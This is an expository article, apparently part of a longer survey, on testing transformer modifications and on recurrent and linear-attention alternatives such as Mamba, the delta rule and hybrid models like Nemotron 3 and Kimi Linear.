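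An apparent improvement can come from a lucky random seed. The seed determines a network's starting weights, and two identical designs with different seeds end up with slightly different scores. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes a new design that led its baseline at 30 checkpoints in the training of a model with 123 million weights, but runs with other seeds showed that the lead came from that one seed. Testing many ideas increases the risk of a false improvement. With 19 useless changes and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look like an improvement.

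**The gain shrinks as the model grows.** In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting the network with smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model of 100 million weights but by only 0.003 in one of 1.5 billion. The effect returned after the researchers dealt with two other parts of the transformer that were suppressing it, so a lost gain can sometimes be recovered. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as the baseline at 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. One likely reason is that large models are easier to train well, so a change that mostly makes a small model less sensitive to its settings does little for a large one.

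**A small increase in loss can accompany a large drop in benchmark scores.** In the 2021 test, a variant called transparent attention had a final loss 2% worse than the baseline's, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 71.66 to 54.31. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found a similar gap when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which weighs each earlier token separately. The loss rose 2.4%, while the average score on twelve benchmarks fell from 48% to 32%. Accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a story, fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid spread attention too thinly to pick out the one earlier word that mattered.

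Benchmarks can also miss weaknesses. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models at Meta, including ordinary transformers and recurrent or linear-attention designs. Some of the recurrent and linear-attention models matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks but did not reliably find a person's birth year in a few statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens.

### A funnel with 1,000 ideas

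These errors matter most when good ideas are rare. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are real improvements. The test passes 80% of the real improvements, but weak baselines and lucky random seeds let through 10% of the other 980. Of the 114 ideas that pass, 16, or 14%, are real improvements. Retesting those 114 independently at a larger scale, with the same error rates, would raise the share to about 57%.

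| Stage | Real improvements left | Duds left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one test | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| After two tests | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| After three tests | 10.2 | 1.0 | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but the result resembles the published record. If someone repeated the test on all 114 apparent successes, about 23 (20%) would pass again, compared with 12% in the 2021 study by the strictest count.

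A second test helps much less if it isn't independent of the first. If it reuses the same badly tuned baseline and half of the duds pass again, only 21% of the ideas that pass both tests are real improvements. A better first test helps about as much as an independent second one. If more seeds and a properly tuned baseline cut the rate at which duds pass from 10% to 2%, 45% of the ideas that pass the first test are real.

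The 80% is probably too high. Allen-Zhu studied Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a learned mix of that vector and those of the three tokens before it. In models of 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was mostly invisible, so a team testing at this scale, which is typical of university projects, would have dropped the idea. With 1 trillion tokens or more, the benefit appeared at every model size. At 8 billion weights, the modified transformer needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary one's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

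Each of his largest runs cost roughly $100,000. At that price, a second test of all 114 candidates would cost $11.4 million and confirm about 13 real improvements. A team with $1 million could test ten candidates. On average, about two would pass, and one of those would not be a real improvement. Large labs therefore have an advantage in architecture research partly because they can afford to test more candidates, apart from how good their ideas are.

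### Whether the failure rate has changed

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent updated the 2021 test. They chose 19 changes, most of which had appeared since, and added each to a modern transformer with 1.2 billion weights. They trained every model on about 23 billion tokens with the same settings and judged it by its average score on the twelve benchmarks. To measure the noise, they trained the baseline with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

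Six of the 19 changes looked like improvements, but only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter test that accounts for the number of changes tried. Softpick subtracts a small amount from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero, so the model ignores tokens of below-average relevance. HybridNorm changes where normalization happens. When the team scaled up to 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down on all three random seeds they tried.

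By this strict count, 2 of 19 changes (11%) passed at the smaller size, and one of those also trained at the larger size. In the 2021 test, 6 of 51 (12%) passed. The two tests used different criteria and neither team chose its list at random, but these results show no sign that published ideas have become more reliable.

Small tests may be decent at showing whether a change helps, even if they are poor at ranking the changes. The team trained the baseline and seven promising changes to completion at 3 billion weights, and all seven still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their order was scrambled, however, with Softpick dropping from first to sixth. All seven comparisons rest on a single run of the larger baseline, so an unlucky seed there would make every change look better than it is, though it would have to be very unlucky to account for the gains.

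Some of the changes may also have failed because the test was unfair to them. The team did not tune any change individually, and it implemented only part of HyperConnections, a method reported to improve a far larger mixture-of-experts model. People could raise this objection in 2021, and answering it still takes a lot of computing.

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small tests, provided that researchers tune thoroughly. In models of 4 to 34 million weights, they found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 hyperparameter settings per model size, but no usable one with 4 or 16. They then tested whether to normalize before or after each layer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their experiments favored the accepted answer, normalizing before, and used about as much compute as five training runs of a model with a billion weights.

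Their method assumes that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. That held for the two designs they compared but clearly failed for the sigmoid attention that Zhao and colleagues tested. The method therefore seems safest for changes that leave attention alone, but the designs that might replace the transformer change it. Projecting far beyond the tested sizes was also unreliable, and under one way of fitting the curves the losing design would eventually have won.

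### What the accepted changes add up to

Searching for improvements can be worthwhile even if only one in ten works, because the gains compound. Ten changes that each cut the required compute by a factor of 1.1 would together cut it by a factor of 2.6, and twenty would cut it by a factor of 6.7. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would pay for many failed experiments to get savings that large.

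In practice the gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues, who compared LSTMs with transformers, also measured the common upgrades one at a time, and most had a multiplier below 2. Together with the switch from the LSTM, these multiply to 21.7 at small scale, but a model with all of them reached only 7.9. Their total multiplier for 2012 to 2023 falls to about 2.6 after dividing out the transformer's share and that of a better balance between model size and training data. The remaining 2.6 covers everything else they counted, including mixture of experts. They left out better tokenizers and better data as too uncertain, but by the estimates they cite, these could multiply the 2.6 by up to 5.

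Allen-Zhu's best transformer with 8 billion weights matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on standard benchmarks after training on one fifteenth as much text. Canon layers account for a factor of about 1.4 in that fifteenfold reduction. Most of the rest presumably came from cleaner, partly rewritten training text and careful tuning, neither of which is an architectural change.

A proposed successor therefore has to beat a transformer improved by years of such work, and the transformer can still adopt ideas from competing designs. The short-range mixing in Canon layers was already standard in recurrent designs such as Mamba. Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion weights and Marin with 535 billion, have since added a version of it to their attention layers.

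## Mamba and the return of recurrence

Mamba is a neural network architecture that processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton University published it in December 2023, six years after the transformer replaced recurrence with attention. Like an LSTM, a Mamba model carries a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token, so it needs no key-value cache, but it trains faster on GPUs than an LSTM does. Researchers soon found that this summary loses details that attention keeps, so the largest models with Mamba layers, which come from Nvidia, still contain some attention layers.

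### Attention without the softmax

The simplest way to turn attention into a recurrence is to remove the softmax. Ordinary attention gives each earlier token j a weight that depends on the match between its key k(j) and the current query q. Leaving out the scaling by √d, the output is

Σ exp(q · k(j)) v(j) / Σ exp(q · k(j))

where v(j) is the token's value and both sums run over all tokens so far. The exponential locks q and k(j) together. The model cannot compute any part of the sums until the query arrives, so it has to store every key and value.

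Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with φ(q) · φ(k(j)), where φ is a simple function that acts on each vector separately. Now φ(q) is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sums:

φ(q) · [Σ φ(k(j)) v(j)ᵀ] / φ(q) · [Σ φ(k(j))]

Nothing inside the brackets depends on the query. The model can build both sums as it reads and throw the individual keys and values away:

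S(t) = S(t−1) + φ(k(t)) v(t)ᵀ

z(t) = z(t−1) + φ(k(t))

S is a matrix with one row for each number in φ(k) and one column for each number in the value, and z is a vector. Neither grows as the text gets longer, and each new token takes the same amount of computation. The result is a recurrent network derived from attention.

The two kinds of attention are not equivalent, because no φ with a finite number of outputs reproduces the exponential exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a φ that makes every entry positive. Their model generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer, with similar quality on images and speech recognition. Language was harder, judging by the poor results of a similar design, the Performer, in tests by Tay and colleagues. One weakness of the 2020 design is that the formula for S only adds, so old information stays in the table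 even when it is no longer relevant.

### From S4 to Mamba

State space models reach a similar recurrence from signal processing, where engineers describe how a system's internal state responds to an input over time. S4, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this to sequences of tokens:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x(t) is one number from the token's vector, h(t) is a state of N numbers, and y(t) is the output. A determines how much of the old state remains, B how the new input changes the state, and C how the layer computes the output from it. A layer runs one such system for each of the D numbers in the token's vector, so its whole state has D × N numbers.

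S4 learns A, B and C in training and then uses the same ones at every token. Writing out the recurrence gives

y(t) = CB x(t) + CAB x(t−1) + CA²B x(t−2) + …

which is a convolution, a fixed list of weights that slides along the sequence. Chips can compute it for all positions at once. But the weight on an earlier token depends only on how long ago it appeared, whatever the token was. That suits audio, where the signal changes smoothly, better than text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, illustrated the problem with a task in which a model has to memorize a few tokens scattered at random among filler. Fixed weights can't separate the two, because the gaps are different every time.

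Mamba makes the system "selective" by computing B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. The layer keeps a fraction exp(ΔA) of its old state, where A is a learned negative number, and adds the new input in proportion to Δ. With A = −1, a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state and adds almost nothing, while a Δ of 3 keeps 5% and adds the new input strongly. After training, the layer can leave its state almost unchanged after a filler word and clear out the old topic when a new one starts.

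The factor exp(ΔA) serves the same purpose as an LSTM's forget gate. An LSTM computes its gates partly from the previous hidden state, while Mamba computes Δ, B and C only from the current token's vector. Mamba can therefore compute them for every token before the recurrence starts, so each step has the form h(new) = a × h(old) + b, with a and b already known.

Two steps of this form merge into one. Suppose the first has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the second a = 0.5 and b = 2. Starting from a state of 4, the first step gives 3 and the second 3.5. The merged step has a = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and b = 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, and it also turns 4 into 3.5. A parallel scan uses this to process a passage of 512 tokens. It merges neighboring steps into 256 pairs at the same time, then merges the pairs into 128 groups of four, and reaches a single merged step after nine rounds. About eight more rounds fill in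 the states in between, for a total of roughly 17 rounds instead of the 512 an LSTM needs. On an Nvidia A100, Mamba ran up to three times faster than earlier methods, partly because Gu and Dao also avoided moving the large intermediate states in and out of slow memory.

### Memory and the 2023 results

The illustrative transformer from the first section has 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. A Mamba model of the same shape with N = 16 has a state of 8,192 × 16 numbers in each layer. At 2 bytes per number, the state takes about 16 MB across all 60 layers, as much as the transformer's cache for 64 tokens. At a million tokens, the transformer's cache takes 246 GB, while the Mamba model's state still takes about 16 MB.

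Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion weights beat transformers of the same size and matched transformers twice as large. It scored an average of 4 points higher on common-sense questions than Pythia-3B, an open transformer, and also beat Pythia-7B. Mamba generated text five times faster than transformers of similar size. On artificial copying tasks, it stayed accurate past a million tokens, and it also did well on audio and DNA.

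These results made Mamba the most prominent challenger to the transformer, but the language models tested were small even then. The comparison with the best transformer training recipes went only up to 1 billion weights. Common-sense questions are also short, so they barely test whether a model can find something it read much earlier.

### What a fixed state loses

Suppose a text gives the locker codes 7 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. A linear-attention layer uses the two-number keys (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C, which φ leaves unchanged. After the layer reads A and B, the table S is (7, 3) and z is (1, 1). A query equal to A's key returns 7/1 = 7, and one equal to B's key returns 3/1 = 3, both correct.

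Adding C changes S to (10, 7) and z to (1.6, 1.8). The query for A now returns 10/1.6 = 6.25. An attention layer that stores the three pairs separately, with queries 20 times as long as the keys to make the softmax sharp, still gets every code right after rounding:

| Locker | Code in the text | Fixed table after A and B | Fixed table after A, B and C | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6.25 | 7.00 |
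| B | 3 | 3 | 3.89 | 3.04 |
| C | 5 | not yet given | 4.83 | 4.96 |

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the third key has to overlap with the others, and its value leaks into theirs. Longer keys would make room for more values before any had to overlap, but every fixed length has a limit. A selective model could clear A's code to make room for C's, but whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is asked later.

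In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this limit. A two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially long in relation to its size, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so if there are more possible strings than that, two of them must produce the same state, and the model can't reproduce both. In their tests of pretrained language models, transformers were also far better at copying and retrieving information from the text.

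Real models fail at lengths thousands of times shorter than the counting limit allows. The 16 MB state above has about 126 million bits, and a random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so in principle the state could store some 7 million tokens. The models probably fall short because they have to write facts into the state and read them out with a few simple multiplications, and the facts interfere with one another as the locker codes do. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) also identifies retrieval from earlier text as the key bottleneck for recurrent models. Retrieval matters in practice because people often ask a chatbot about one clause in a contract or one function in a program.

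### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, along with a result that made state space models and linear attention look like one family. In the notation of linear attention, and leaving out a scaling factor, a head of Mamba-2 computes

S(t) = α(t) S(t−1) + k(t) v(t)ᵀ

and reads the table with a query. The factor α(t), between 0 and 1, is the share that survives. If α(t) is always 1, the formula is linear attention without the normalizing vector z. Mamba-2 is therefore linear attention that can forget, and both are attention in which something simpler than a softmax determines how much each earlier token counts.

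The connection was useful because attention runs very efficiently on graphics processors. Mamba-2 cuts the text into chunks, handles each chunk with large matrix multiplications in the style of attention, and uses the recurrence only to pass the state from one chunk to the next. To make this possible, Dao and Gu used a single α for each head's whole table, where Mamba had used separate rates for different entries. Mamba-2 trains faster as a result, but *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is less accurate than Mamba when the two use the same amount of compute to run.

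Mamba-3, which Gu and Dao also worked on, is designed to recover the lost quality and make better use of the chip during text generation. One change makes each update draw on the previous token's input as well as the current one. This builds short-range mixing into the recurrence, and adding the separate short convolution found in most recurrent models no longer helped.

Another change lets the state rotate, which helps the model determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If every 1 rotates the state by half a turn, the state's final direction gives the answer. An ordinary Mamba state can shrink but never reverse direction, because α is always positive. Mamba-3 scored 100 on this task and Mamba-2 scored 0.9, on a scale where guessing gives about 0. On arithmetic with brackets, Mamba-3 scored 88 and gated DeltaNet, a rival form of linear attention, scored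 94.

The last change uses computing power that would otherwise be wasted. When a recurrent model writes a token, the chip spends most of its time moving the state to and from memory. The chip does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 could do about 295. Lahoti and colleagues therefore built a variant that feeds four inputs into the state at each step instead of one. This variant does up to four times as much arithmetic as Mamba-2 in about the same time.

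They compared the designs by training models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. The first column of scores below shows the average over seven standard benchmarks. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract specific facts from documents of up to 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Benchmark average | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
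| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3 with four inputs | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |
| Hybrid, five Mamba-3 layers per attention layer | not listed | 58.5 | 65.9 |

Mamba-3 beats the transformer on the usual benchmarks but does much worse at extracting facts from text, even when the text is only 2,000 tokens long. Allen-Zhu found the same split with birth years. A hybrid that uses attention in only one sixth of its layers beats the transformer on both extraction tests, and Lahoti and colleagues expect people to use recurrent layers mainly in such hybrids.

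The speed advantage also depends on length. On the team's combined test of reading a prompt and generating text, the transformer Llama-3.2-1B took about as long as Mamba-3 at 512 tokens, 1.7 times as long at 4,096 and seven times as long at 16,384. Mamba-3 was slower at reading the prompt at every length tested, so its whole advantage came from generation. Faster generation is useful now that models write long chains of reasoning and agents run for hours.

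### Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron 3

Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2024, was an early large hybrid. It has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Nvidia went further with the Nemotron 3 family, whose weights anyone can download. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a stack made up mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers that give the model exact access to every token. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the smallest model has 31.6 billion weights and uses 3.2 billion per token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest, which has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion per token and accepts texts of a million tokens.

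Ultra has a much larger state than the first Mamba. Each of its Mamba-2 layers has 256 heads with a table of 64 × 128 numbers each, or about 2.1 million numbers per layer. This is 16 times the state of the illustrative Mamba model, which has vectors of the same length. At 2 bytes per number, it takes 4.2 MB. An attention layer in Ultra needs only 512 bytes per token, because its heads share two sets of keys and values and Nvidia stores each number in a single byte. The two kinds of layer therefore use the same amount of memory at 8,192 tokens. The Mamba-2 layer uses more below that length and about 128 times less at a million tokens.

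Nvidia measured Ultra's maximum speed with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000. Ultra produced 5.9 times as many tokens per second as the Chinese model GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as many as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as many as Qwen 3.5. Nvidia ran Ultra on its own software and the others on a different program, so part of the difference may come from the software rather than the architecture. The gap is smallest for Qwen 3.5, which has linear-attention layers of its own.

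In October 2026 Nvidia followed up with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Super has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion per token. Nvidia compared it with Ultra and several rival open models under the same conditions:

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 51.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
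| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 60.7 | 54.8 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 68.6 | 75.2 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| GraphWalks (tracing links in a long list) | 89.7 | 63.3 | 76.2 | 65.4 | 88.4 |

Super beats the much larger Ultra at software work but is well behind the three rivals. Its selling point is speed. In a simulated agent workload that guaranteed each user at least 50 tokens a second, it delivered 1.9 times the throughput of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. The models differ in training data and much else, so these scores can't show how Mamba affects quality.

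On the two long-text tests, Super has the best score on GraphWalks, where prompts can run to nearly a million tokens, and the worst on AA-LCR, whose documents add up to about 100,000. Its training history suggests that architecture explains only part of this difference. While developing Super, Nvidia trained it on software-engineering data in passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and its score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell to 33.5 at a million tokens. A short extra training stage of 9 billion tokens raised the score to 81.0 without changing the layers.

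### Converting a trained transformer

Training a hybrid from scratch costs as much as training any other large model, so few teams can compare designs. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's cloud division, describes a cheaper method. The team starts with a trained transformer and substitutes recurrent layers for the attention layers that are easiest to replace. The new layers start with weights taken from the old ones, since queries, keys and values have counterparts in both. The team briefly trains each new layer to imitate the one it replaced, then trains the whole model to predict the next token.

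Alibaba trained its transformer Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens. Converting it to a hybrid took fewer than 150 billion, less than 0.5% of that number. The hybrid version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 replaces half of the attention layers. It needs roughly half as much memory as the original and writes up to 2.3 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It also scored 3.8 points higher on reasoning benchmarks, but that gain came from the extra training rather than from the new layers. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the original transformer the same training, the hybrid scored within about 1% of it.

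The low cost does not include training the original transformer. A small team can use the method to make an existing model cheaper to run, but the team still depends on the labs that train transformers.

Priming also allowed a comparison of recurrent layers under identical conditions. Gated KalmaNet, which updates its state by solving a small regression problem at each step, did best on long reasoning tasks, followed by Gated DeltaNet and then Mamba-2, the layer in Nemotron 3. All three beat layers that kept an exact record of only the most recent tokens, even when that record took up two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. The models compared all began as transformers, so the ranking might differ for models trained from scratch.

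## Linear attention in large models: MiniMax, Kimi and Qwen

In October 2025 two Chinese AI companies came to opposite conclusions about linear attention. MiniMax, which had released two large hybrid models that used it, explained why its next model, M2, went back to ordinary attention in every layer. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, published a hybrid that scored higher than a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Moonshot has since used that design in a model almost sixty times larger. MiniMax has again moved away from ordinary attention, but not back to linear attention.

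### Why MiniMax went back

MiniMax-01 and its successor M1 mixed ordinary attention layers with layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M1 had 456 billion weights and used 45.9 billion of them per token, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. M2 had 229.9 billion weights and used 9.8 billion per token. Sebastian Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes several of its design choices as fairly conventional, including its use of ordinary attention.

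Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the choice of full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He regards linear attention as a way to save compute, so in his view a hybrid's savings matter only if it matches an ordinary transformer in quality.

The quality problem was hard to see at first. While MiniMax was developing MiniMax-01, the usual benchmarks, such as MMLU and LongBench, showed no difference between a hybrid and an ordinary transformer. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means answering a question by combining several pieces of information. To work out where the author of a cited report was born, for example, a model has to find the report, then its author, then the author's birthplace. Each step depends on the one before, so small losses in recall can add up. If one model finds the right item 95% of the time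 and another 85% of the time, they are 10 points apart on a single lookup but 29 points apart on a chain of four, where they score 81% and 52%.

MiniMax wrote its own tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match ordinary attention on them. The team did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, and finding out would have been expensive. Sun writes that harder tasks need far more compute to give a statistically clear result, which is a problem for linear attention research because compute is scarce. Some problems appear only in large runs. M1 had serious numerical precision problems during reinforcement learning, which the team understood only after going back to analyze Lightning Attention. The training data also keeps changing, so an experiment on last month's mix might give the opposite result today.

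The software was immature too. In theory linear attention takes less compute than ordinary attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but in practice memory traffic slows it down, even in training. The recurrent state also has to be stored at higher numerical precision than a key-value cache. Providers also have to support prefix caching, which means reusing the model's work on the start of a conversation when the next message arrives. A key-value cache has a separate entry for every token, so the program can keep the entries that still apply and drop the rest. A recurrent state blends all the tokens into one table, so the program can resume only from points where it saved a copy.

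MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens. When the team took a model with ordinary attention and continued training it with the new layers, its performance fell as texts got longer. Sun attributes this to some attention heads learning early in training to retrieve information from anywhere in the text, which later training can hardly change. The team could have left those heads unchanged, but he thought it nearly impossible to find them all by hand.

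Lan, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance have since automated a similar search over whole layers instead of heads, in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). They give every attention layer in a trained transformer a linear-attention copy and a number between 0 and 1 that blends the two. Then they freeze all the weights and train only these numbers on long documents containing hidden random passkeys, with a penalty for relying on ordinary attention. The layers with the highest numbers keep ordinary attention. The search takes 20 million tokens, compared with 20 billion and 50 billion for two earlier methods.

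Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on more efficient attention, though many readers took the post as a verdict against every form of it. tscholak, who was building hybrids at the time, argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had made no such claim. In June 2026 MiniMax released M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Sparse attention keeps the softmax and stores keys and values for every token, but each new token attends to only a selected subset of them. MiniMax reports in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) that, at a million tokens, this makes reading a prompt 9.7 times faster and writing 15.6 times faster. M3.1-Flash, from October 2026, uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

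Sparse attention avoids two of the problems on Sun's list. The model can still look up any single token, and prefix caching works more or less as before. Sparse attention does much less to reduce memory use, because the cache still grows with every token.

### The delta rule

Moonshot focused on building a better linear-attention layer. Plain linear attention adds new values to its table without removing the old ones, which causes errors when information changes. In the locker example from the previous section, after the layer reads that locker A has code 7 and locker B has code 3, the table S is (7, 3). If A's code later changes to 2, the layer adds 2 to the old value, so S becomes (9, 3) and the running sum of keys, z, becomes (2, 1). A query for A then returns 9/2 = 4.5, the average of the old and new codes, instead of 2.

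The delta rule corrects the stored value. The layer first looks up what the table holds for the current key, then compares the result with the new value and adds only the difference:

S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t) k(t) e(t)

e(t) = v(t)ᵀ − k(t)ᵀ S(t−1)

Here e(t) is the error in the stored value, and β(t) is the fraction of that error to correct. The layer computes β(t), which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. The lookup for A returns 7, so the error is 2 − 7 = −5, and with β = 1 the table becomes (2, 3). A now has its new code, B is unchanged, and the layer no longer needs z.

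*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains the delta rule as a form of training. It treats S as a very small model that should return v when given k, with the squared error ½|Sᵀk − v|². One step of gradient descent on this error, with step size β, is exactly the delta rule, so the layer trains S on the text while processing it.

The rule does not enlarge the table. The earlier example had a third locker, C, with code 5 and the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the keys of A and B. Starting from (7, 3), the lookup for C returns 4.2 + 2.4 = 6.6, so the error is 5 − 6.6 = −1.6 and the table becomes (6.04, 1.72).

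| Locker | Code in the text | Adding, with division by z | Delta rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6.25 | 6.04 |
| B | 3 | 3.89 | 1.72 |
| C | 5 | 4.83 | 5.00 |

The newest code is now exact, but the two older ones are less accurate than before. The delta rule is good at replacing outdated information, but a table that is too small still loses some information.

It also leaves old entries in place until a similar key comes along to overwrite them. Gated DeltaNet, a design from outside Moonshot, therefore adds a gate, a number α(t) between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole table before each correction. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, write the combined update in a form equivalent to

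S(t) = α(t) S(t−1) + β(t) k(t) (v(t)ᵀ − α(t) k(t)ᵀ S(t−1))

The gate can clear out information about a finished topic that later text would not overwrite. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, has a separate gate for each number in the key. With gates of 1 and 0.5, the table (7, 3) becomes (7, 1.5), so the layer keeps A's code and halves B's. If all the gates are equal, the update matches Gated DeltaNet's. The strength of the correction, β, is still a single number per head, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes.

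| Layer | How old information fades | How new information enters | A model that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning Attention-2 | At a rate that ignores the text | The layer adds it | Ling 2.6 flash |
| Mamba-2 | At a rate that depends on the current token | The layer adds it | Nemotron 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | At a rate that depends on the current token | The layer corrects the stored value | Qwen3.5 |
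| Kimi Delta Attention | At a separate rate for each number in the key | The layer corrects the stored value | Kimi K3 |

Moonshot compared three of these layers in tiny two-layer models on artificial tasks. The models had to repeat random tokens in reverse order, look up the values of several keys, and keep track of 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate at every sequence length tested, from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba-2 failed all three tasks. The differences in the table may help explain why MiniMax and Moonshot disagreed, since the layer MiniMax tried has neither a correction step nor a gate that responds to the text.

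### How Kimi Linear compared with a transformer

Kimi Linear repeats a pattern of three Kimi Delta Attention layers and one ordinary attention layer, because Moonshot did not trust even its improved layer to recall details on its own. The ordinary layers use multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values to save memory. The team chose the ratio by training small models with equal compute and comparing their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better).

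| Linear layers per ordinary layer | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on separate high-quality text |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The first and third rows differ by about 1% in loss. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, where loss falls as C^(−0.05), that would be a compute multiplier of about 1.2.

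To see whether the advantage held as models grew, the team trained transformers that used between 653 million and 1.7 billion weights per token. They tuned the settings of each transformer separately, then trained the hybrids with the same settings. The hybrids still needed less compute to reach the same loss, and the result is more convincing because the tuning favored the transformers. However, the models read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so neither experiment tested recall over long texts.

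The main comparison did. Moonshot trained three models with 48 billion weights, each of which used 3 billion per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first had only ordinary attention, the second was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and the third was Kimi Linear. *Kimi Linear* includes these scores:

| Benchmark | Ordinary attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
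| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding items in long text) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (reasoning over long text) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining facts from several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat the transformer on almost every short test and on the long-text average. The transformer won by one to two points on LongBench v2 and Frames, the two benchmarks in the set closest to the multi-hop reasoning that troubled MiniMax. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are consistent with what Sun described.

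He had also asked in his post whether reinforcement learning would work with a form of attention that requires less computation. Moonshot trained both models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using identical settings, and Kimi Linear's accuracy rose faster on both the training problems and separate tests.

The savings grow with the length of the text. Three of every four layers in Kimi Linear have no key-value cache, so it needs up to 75% less memory for the cache. The two designs processed prompts of up to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed, but Kimi Linear was 2.3 times faster at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times faster at a million. At a million tokens it also generated text up to six times faster.

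Moonshot gave the ordinary attention layers no information about word order, because the recurrent layers already encode it. A version with the usual rotary positions did about as well on short texts but averaged 51.8 on long ones, slightly below the transformer.

### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

Kimi Linear was small for a 2025 model. It used 3 billion weights per token, compared with 45.9 billion for M1, so it could not test Sun's point that weaknesses show up only at scale. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a better test because it has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use ordinary attention.

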